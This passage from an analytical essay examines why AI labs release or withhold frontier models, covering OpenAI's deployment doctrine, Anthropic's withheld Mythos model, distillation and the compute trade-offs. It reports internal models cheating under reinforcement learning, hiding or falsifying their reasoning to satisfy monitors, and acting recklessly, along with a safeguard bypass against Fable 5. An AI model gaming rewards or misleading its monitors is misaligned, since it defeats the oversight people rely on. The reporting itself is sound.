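Finally, OpenAI argues that broad access spreads power, a reason that had become more prominent by 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that they did not want power to concentrate among a few companies, governments or individuals, and made it a goal to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Of the four reasons, this is the strongest argument for giving the public something close to the best model, because people with a model two years out of date would have little power compared with a company that has the latest.

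A dominant company would also find this reason the hardest to act on, because it would be giving away its own power. Even if it shared its best model, it could later raise the price or close accounts, and its customers would have nowhere else to go. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept part of this point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 30, 2026, credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

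### Telling a principle from a profitable policy

OpenAI earns most of its money by selling access to its models, so it would probably release them even if it didn't believe in iterative deployment. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the company to an imagined ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise requires little of the company at first, and the company can decide when the threat has become real.

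The 2023 text did point to OpenAI's cap on shareholder returns, which was meant partly to keep the company from being tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The company's stated principles have also continued to fit its business plans. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that the principles Altman published in April 2026 also justify OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, which Altman admitted look "weird" next to its revenue.

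The doctrine may still be sincere, since a company can believe in a policy that also makes it rich. But it is hard to predict what the company would do if its beliefs conflicted with its financial interests.

Releasing a model when far ahead of rivals would help to show this, as would releasing one at a loss, but neither is enough by itself. A company that is far ahead may release a model because it can charge a high price, and a company that loses money on a release may be trying to gain market share. The table shows which motives could explain a release in each situation.

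| | Release makes money | Release loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | Principle, profit or fear of losing customers | Principle or a bid for market share |
| Far ahead | Principle or profit | Principle is the likeliest |

OpenAI's history has no clean example of the last case. It began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in June 2020, when no other company sold anything comparable. That is good evidence that OpenAI would release a model without close rivals, but the company needed the revenue. It was also well ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, after six months of internal use. GPT-2 comes closest because OpenAI gave the weights away, but it withheld the full model until others had caught up.

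Withholding a model doesn't prove that a lab is acting on principle either, because caution can be profitable. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to Anthropic, including Amodei, have followed the same strategy of "scare, hype, release" ever since. He also points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July, between the second and third stages of GPT-2's release. The investment doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated the danger to attract money, but outsiders can't treat restraint as proof of a sacrifice unless they know what the lab gave up.

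### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), began with almost the opposite of OpenAI's doctrine. Its founders planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without releasing products along the way, because they saw commercial pressure as a danger to safety. SSI competes for money and staff but has no customers to lose, so its views on release are useful evidence of what a company would do without that pressure.

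In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race", which forces them to make difficult trade-offs. He also argued that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their staff's time to develop product features, so their research advantage over SSI is smaller than one would expect from their budgets.

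But when Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He gave two reasons the plan might change: superintelligence might take a long time, and there is a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people can see it. An essay about future AI may be interesting, he explained, but watching an AI do something affects people in a completely different way. He said even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will be. He expected that once its power became visible, governments and the public would want to do something, and AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety.

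Sutskever said he had changed his mind about this over the past year and that the change might affect the company's plans. He added that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, because the first superintelligence would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but still has to learn each job. This only partly answers OpenAI's worry about sudden jumps, because although the steps after the first release might be small, the first release could introduce the public to a system that learns better than any human.

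Sutskever's reasons for release are close to OpenAI's first reason, that society has to experience AI in order to prepare for it, and don't involve losing customers. They persuaded him even though he had founded his company on the opposite plan, which suggests that the argument for iterative deployment can persuade people apart from competitive pressure. The Marketing AI Institute, whose founder Paul Roetzer considered the remarks a hedge, suggested, however, that market dynamics may force even the most safety-focused laboratories to release products along the way, which a founder would be unlikely to admit in an interview.

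Investors do not necessarily push a company like SSI towards release, though. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary, includes the joke that a company without a product is safe because investors can't yet judge it by its revenue. It is also much easier to change one's mind than to change a policy, and SSI had still released no notable model eight months after the interview.

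### Reserving models for internal use

OpenAI said in 2025 that if a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. By autumn 2026, people at the leading companies were seriously discussing such options.

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources said people in and around both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some questioned whether the companies should train new models at all.

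The sources raised two main technical concerns. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The second is a particular problem for iterative deployment, because people can learn from a model's faults only if they notice them.

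Some people's solution was for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 idea of releasing what the AI has made. It would spread some of the benefits, but outsiders could not test the models themselves and would depend on what the companies chose to build.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. Neither spokesperson said whether their company would reserve its future models for internal use.

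The report is good evidence that the debate was serious, since so many people described it, but it is weaker evidence about what the companies will do, because the sources were anonymous and a debate among staff doesn't set company policy. OpenAI was still releasing new models that month, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, so they evidently expected commercial pressure for release to remain strong.

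OpenAI's new rules, published on November 18, are more concrete. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes each stage. Researchers train the model without live internet access. Before other staff can use it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests, examines the alerts from internal use, and has outside parties test its most capable models.

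Iterative deployment originally relied on public use as an important source of evidence about safety. With the review, OpenAI now wants strong evidence before the public gets the model, and its own staff provide some of it by using the model first. The more the company can learn this way, the less it needs public release to find faults.

The rules widen the calendar gap only if a model spends longer in internal use before release. The first review can delay internal use as well. If it keeps a model from staff for a month and everything else happens a month later, the gap stays the same.

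OpenAI still judges its own models. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A strong launch by a rival could therefore influence a close decision. But safety concerns can still prevail. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though strong competitors were close behind, and it had already reported in August that higher security standards for its research had brought "great cost and delays". If companies can't make their newest models safe, they could stop iterative release altogether, even when they have close rivals, though so far safety concerns have only delayed or stopped particular models.

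On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. OpenAI also argued in a statement that day that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and described its own recent pause as a disadvantage for this reason, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

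Unlike keeping a finished model internal, delays like Anthropic's also slow the internal models. Suppose a company's models improve by two points a month and it releases each one after three months, so the public is six points behind the company. If extra safety work halves the pace and stretches the delay to five months, the public waits longer for each model but is only five points behind.

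## Why a company in a race may withhold its best model

Companies can also hold a model back to get ahead of competitors. On September 5, 2026, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding tool Codex, wrote on X that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that the model had raised productivity enough for OpenAI to launch some things at its next developer conference instead of in mid-2027 (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

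Sottiaux's remark points to the strongest objection to the argument from competition. Rivals can take customers from a company that withholds its best model, but they can also catch up by using a model that it releases. If they gain enough this way, the company does better by withholding the model, and the second premise is false. If the company can also keep its customers with a weaker model, the third premise is false too.

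The post is weaker evidence of how much exclusive use is worth, because Sottiaux had a new product to promote and was describing launch plans, not research results. OpenAI also gave up the advantage by releasing Astra, so it apparently expected to gain more by selling the model.

### What rivals can do with a released model

To distil a model, a rival sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones where it can, and trains its own model on the rest. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University did this for under $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a small Meta model on them. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the newly trained model's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's.

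The resemblance was partly superficial. Later that year, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, found that such copies picked up a stronger model's confident style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy, or in abilities the examples didn't cover. To copy more than the style, a rival needs many more examples and a good model to start from.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has a stake in the accusation, since it has long argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China. If its account is right, rivals can start copying a model almost as soon as it is released.

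A rival can also benefit from a model without copying it, by paying to use it to write code and run experiments. Liberty notes that Meta, which builds competing models, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Acharya and Delaney expected companies to become less willing to share such tools as the tools got better at technical work.

A company can limit what rivals gain from its model without withholding it entirely. It can close suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning, or train the public version to refuse frontier AI research. Patel thinks such refusals might be sensible because they would stop foreign rivals from using American models to build better ones. They would also leave the developer with an ability its customers lack. In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic used its top model for frontier research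 but had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same. If this critic's description of the policy is fair, a developer can sell a model to the public while reserving for itself the use that matters most in the race.

### How a private lead could grow

The more a model speeds up AI research, the more a company can gain by being the only one to use it. The most detailed figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), which covers coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

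That doesn't mean research became 3.1 times faster. People still set the priorities, and over the previous six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's November update, agents working without help in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

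METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The Rundown AI points out that the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

These figures concern the benefit of having a strong model, which a company keeps after release because its own researchers can still use it. But by releasing the model, the company loses part of its advantage over rivals. How much it loses depends on what the rivals already have.

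Suppose two companies would each gain two points a month on some scale without AI help, and the leader's newest model doubles its pace to four. If the leader keeps the model to itself and the rival has nothing like it, the lead grows by two points a month, or 12 in half a year. If the leader sells the model and the rival uses it equally well, both gain four points a month and the lead stays the same. But a close rival probably has a strong model of its own. If that model already lets the rival gain 3.6 points a month, the leader gets only 2.4 extra points from half a year of secrecy. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a company that is already far ahead, or to one that expects even a small lead to decide the race.

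The example leaves out compounding. If each unreleased model helps to build the next before competitors catch up with the last, the company's lead can keep growing even though it eventually releases every model. Liberty thinks the key question is whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expects less from internal use, because many bottlenecks remain when model development speeds up. OpenAI also expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says computing power may become a more important limit.

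### Chips for customers or for research

A company that releases a model has to run it for customers on chips that its researchers could otherwise use. EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. If OpenAI was short of chips, it could have sold that capacity instead, so it presumably valued the research more. If it had chips to spare, the cost to OpenAI was much lower than the list price.

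Researchers also seem able to put spare chips to use quickly. In August, after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. These figures cover only one week and one kind of work, but OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by new controls will go to other research.

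In the decision rule, K is the research value of the computing that customers would use. The company with close rivals stood to gain 400 and lose 300 by releasing its best model, with K making up 150 of the loss. If better agents triple the research value of the same chips, K rises to 450 and the total loss to 600, so the company withholds the model despite its rivals. It would withhold the model at any K above 250.

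A company that withholds its best model can still sell a smaller one trained on that model's answers. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to train a model with roughly a twentieth as many weights. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same small model solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released both models, but another company could sell only the smaller one.

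The table applies the rule to both options, using the invented figures given earlier for the smaller model. The smaller model's K also triples, from 70 to 210.

| Situation | Model released | For release | Against | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original K | Best | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Original K | Smaller | 360 | 170 | 190 |
| K tripled | Best | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| K tripled | Smaller | 360 | 310 | 50 |
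| K tripled, stronger rival product | Best | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| K tripled, stronger rival product | Smaller | 230 | 310 | −80 |

A stronger product from a rival forced the company to release its best model under the original K. If K is tripled, the same launch makes even the smaller model unprofitable, so the company's best option is to release neither and rely on its older products. Releasing the best model would pay only if losing customers cost the company more than 500 a month, instead of 300, which could happen if its older products fell far enough behind.

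### What AI researchers expected

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

Ten people expected companies to keep such models from the public, four expected release, and six gave mixed answers, some of whom thought it would depend on the company. More people expected greater internal use than the first and third groups combined, so at least one of them must have predicted public release or taken no clear position on it. These views are consistent, because a company can release one model and keep another.

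The table shows how many interviews included each reason. One person could give several, including reasons on both sides.

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
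| | | Customers' specialised uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

One participant expected that if a company tried to keep such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Government intervention of this kind has little to do with competition for customers. The argument about specialised uses is commercial, because AI companies know little about most other fields and may earn more by letting experts in those fields use the model than by trying to do all the work themselves.

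The study is more useful as a collection of reasons than as a forecast. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and seven worked at frontier companies at the time. The 157 people who were invited but did not take part may have had different views. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the transcripts by whether participants expected release. One researcher alone devised the categories of reasons, and nobody measured whether a second person would have counted the reasons the same way.

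Astra's release has since partly tested these predictions. OpenAI said the model made its staff much more productive, yet sold it to the public, as the minority had predicted. But on September 8, five days after the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Liberty, the company credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", running as around 10,000 agents at once. OpenAI had released a model that could speed up research while withholding a better one, which is closest to what participants with mixed views expected.

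### Whether the leader can afford to stop selling

Patel predicted in December 2026 that the leading company's incentives would shift further towards secrecy, because the downsides of release would grow sharply while the benefits shrank.

Releasing a model slows down the development of the next one. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that don't help with AI research, such as designing PowerPoint slides. Patel also expects politics to discourage releases. If each new model clearly threatens another group of workers, a company may think that releasing it would provoke the public or the government but that using it privately wouldn't.

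Patel argues that a company will expect to earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current AI. In the decision rule, K and S would rise, while revenue from release would matter less and less.

This is a forecast based on incentives, and its weakest step is the claim about revenue. A withheld model may be useful for research, but that doesn't bring in the cash to pay chip suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it has on hand, so it needs either customers or investors who will fund it without them. Google depends less on AI customers because it has advertising revenue.

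Selling can even leave more computing power for research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and no outside funding. If it sells nothing, it can use all 100 for research every year. If it uses 40 to serve customers, and their payments buy 60 new units a year, research gets 60 units in the first year, 120 in the second and 180 in the third. Selling nothing allows more research in total over two years (200 units to 180) but less over three (300 to 360). A company therefore has a reason to stop selling if it expects the race to end within two years, and a reason to continue if it expects a longer race.

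Revenue may also rise with the value of research. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better models make more work worth paying for, and that customers spend more as they find more value. OpenAI has an interest in saying so. But if R and L doubled while K tripled, releasing the best model would bring in 800 and cost 600, so the company would release it after all.

Close rivals also shorten the period in which secrecy is useful. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) wrote that Astra "won me back" and had become the default choice for most work. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1, and Shumer added a note about it to the review. One reviewer's experience proves little, but it illustrates how quickly a customer can leave and a competitor can respond. A rival that already sells an equally good model has less to learn from the one a company is withholding, so D falls while the threat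 to the company's revenue remains.

A company may therefore do best to use a new model only internally for a few weeks or months, then release it before rivals catch up. It gives up even less by releasing the model if its researchers have already moved on to a stronger one, as OpenAI's researchers apparently had when Astra went on sale.

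## Claude Mythos, a model withheld in a competitive market

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It needed money for chips, OpenAI and Google were competing hard, and the model far outperformed anything Anthropic had on sale. Yet Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to ordinary customers. That decision counts against the claim that competition forces companies to release their best models.

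### From internal use to public sale

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs of strong abilities worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before most staff could use it. Anthropic had never done this before. The model passed, and internal deployment began on February 24.

Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and gave it a limited release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important systems would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

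On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of a new model, separate from the one in April (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic told these organisations to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

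| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Internal deployment of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff and, some weeks later, partners |
| April 7 | Announcement of Mythos Preview and Glasswing | Just over 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Expansion of Glasswing | About 150 more organisations |
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: any customer; Mythos 5: existing partners |
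| June 12 | Suspension of both after a US order | No customers |
| June 26 | US approval for a partial return of Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: some US organisations |
| July 1 | Return of Fable 5 | Fable 5: any customer |

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it replaced the model instead, so the model's calendar gap never closed. Most of the capability gap closed after 105 days, when Fable 5 gave any customer similar ability at most tasks. The capability gap reopened three days later for reasons unrelated to competition.

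Anthropic has continued to offer Fable to the public and restrict access to Mythos. In June, an Anthropic manager told Axios there was no clear timeline for letting more security teams apply for Mythos 5 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. By the end of the year, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone else could buy Fable 5.2.

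### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. Because the same skill can be used to repair software or attack it, Anthropic gave people fixing software a head start.

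Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its safety policy. It judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low, but was concerned that cyberattacks could cause serious damage short of a catastrophe.

In April Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted to block dangerous requests, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. Fable 5 launched with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

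A shortage of chips may have made it easier for Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for partners and Fable 5 at $10, which suggests the later model was cheaper to run. Even so, it planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had capacity to spare. Anthropic did not mention capacity among its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, but a company that can't serve every customer loses less by limiting access.

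### What outsiders could check

On April 7, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. The company described reckless actions by early versions of the model and problems it had found in its own safety procedures. It also concluded that the model had not dramatically sped up AI research, but said it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

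The best independent evidence of the model's abilities came from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. The model completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the exercise, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

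AISI, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, thus confirmed that the model was a real advance. It then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved exercise in three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that abilities can jump like this without a new model release. Anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the model Anthropic had by then.

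Claims about individual flaws were harder to check. Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description without revealing it. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the description in April. Until then, readers cannot judge how serious the flaw was.

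A May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 serious flaws and said that people could not verify and patch them as fast as the model found them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results count against extending that claim to hacking in general, but AISI tested attacks on purpose-built systems, not searches for flaws in real software.

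Outsiders could check much less about the model's other abilities. Glasswing's terms allowed partners to use it only for cybersecurity. Governments and other testers examined some other dangers, but outsiders relied largely on Anthropic for information about how useful Mythos Preview was for AI research.

### Rivals competed over limited access too

On April 14, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a model already on sale, modified to refuse fewer security requests. Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. The speed suggests that it was, but OpenAI had started its access programme in February, before the Mythos announcement.

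OpenAI competed by offering access to more people. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only the most thoroughly vetted would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. It wanted to grant access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and thought it inappropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That looks like a criticism of Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the members.

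In late April, within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI began selling a stronger general model, GPT-5.5, to the public. In AISI's tests it completed the network takeover in three of ten attempts, the same number as the first version of the withheld Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers couldn't use all of that skill, because OpenAI's standard safeguards block many requests to exploit flaws. On May 7 OpenAI offered some defenders of critical infrastructure a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

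Competition therefore seems to have encouraged limited releases as well as public ones. It may also have hurried the release of Fable 5, though nothing Anthropic published shows that a rival changed the date. Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, and by then it had been competing with GPT-5.5 for about seven weeks. But it had already promised in April to work towards a public release of models like Mythos.

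Withheld models can also put pressure on competitors. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it advertised that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while writing about a third as much text. Few of OpenAI's customers had used Mythos Preview, but its published scores still gave OpenAI a target.

Anthropic probably didn't withhold the model mainly to stop rivals learning from it. Google had access to Mythos Preview as a launch partner while the public did not. The restriction to security work would have limited what Google could learn, but a company worried mainly about competitors would probably not have given one access.

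### How the US government intervened

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls to impose the ban. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

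Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to a product recall. Anthropic later ran tests and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

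The government approved returning Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the same outcome. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, after almost 19 days. Anthropic also promised government testers more early access to future models.

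Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that about 20 partners got access. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, saying that such limits kept the best tools from people who needed them. The Commerce Department then approved the public launch, which took place on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

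An executive order of June 2 had directed agencies to set up a system for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access, according to Fortune (2026). For the last days of June, ordinary customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, although their developers wanted to sell them.

Governments had affected release dates before, but mostly outside the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

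Those delays rarely affected the model ranked highest at the time. Britain never had to wait for it, and the EU waited only once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. In the first five months of 2026, the companies held back no publicly released model from either market. The study measures delays from American launch dates, so its figures leave out any time a model is used only inside the company, as Mythos Preview was for its first weeks. The study suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European rules do.

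### Caution, marketing or a harmful delay

Anthropic's conduct fits its explanation fairly well, because it did more than it needed to if it only wanted attention. It gave partners up to $100 million in free use, let a government institute test the model, and kept the hacking abilities restricted even after it began selling Fable.

Marcus sees the whole episode as marketing. He points out that Anthropic added some guardrails to Mythos and sold it two months after calling it too dangerous to release, just as businesses were starting to limit their spending on AI. But Anthropic had said from the start that it would sell models of this class once it had better safeguards, and the product it sold refuses the work that had caused the alarm. His stronger point is that the warnings brought Anthropic publicity, though Anthropic could have welcomed the publicity even if the danger was real.

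*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, though it doesn't question the company's motive for withholding the model. Anthropic's staff were using the model from February, so withholding it from the public did not slow Anthropic down and left everyone else further behind. The essay also estimates that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, because fewer people discover what the model can do.

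According to the essay, a model at this level is quite unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic agreed, so their main disagreement is whether the risk of lesser harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks, justified a delay of a few months. Anthropic's case is somewhat weaker because GPT-5.5, a public model, soon showed similar skills on AISI's tests. But defenders needed a head start precisely because others would soon catch up, as Anthropic had predicted.

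### What happens to the four premises

Mythos counts most against the third premise, that the model a company releases is close to its best. Until June, Anthropic competed with its Opus models while staff and selected partners used a much stronger model. Fable 5 then gave the public nearly the same capability as Mythos 5 for most work, but Anthropic deliberately left a gap in cybersecurity and biology and has kept it in every version since. In August the company also disclosed the stronger, unreleased Model 2.

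The second premise, that a developer loses more than it gains by withholding a model, did not hold for at least the nine weeks between the announcement and Fable 5. In April, the cost of safeguards, S in the decision rule, exceeded any likely revenue. Competition may still have given Anthropic a reason to lower S. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic also had safety reasons to do this, so the episode doesn't show how much longer it would have waited without rivals.

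The case provides little evidence about whether withholding a model loses customers, because Anthropic still had other competitive products to sell. Some buyers may have chosen GPT-5.5 because they couldn't get Mythos, but no public figures show how many. A company with no other competitive products would have run a much greater risk.

Fable 5 supports the fourth premise for ordinary work, since anyone could test the model's coding or its scientific reasoning outside the restricted fields. It did little to make the hacking ability visible, which the public learned about from Anthropic, its partners and government testers both before and after the launch.

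## How far internal models have run ahead of released ones

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before customers could buy something comparable. Few other gaps have known start and end dates, because companies announce when they release a model but rarely say when their employees began using it. They also seldom publish scores for their best internal models. Still, the dates and scores that have come out since 2022 allow a rough estimate of the gap.

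### Where to start counting

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, about seven months later. Staff began using it about six months before the release.

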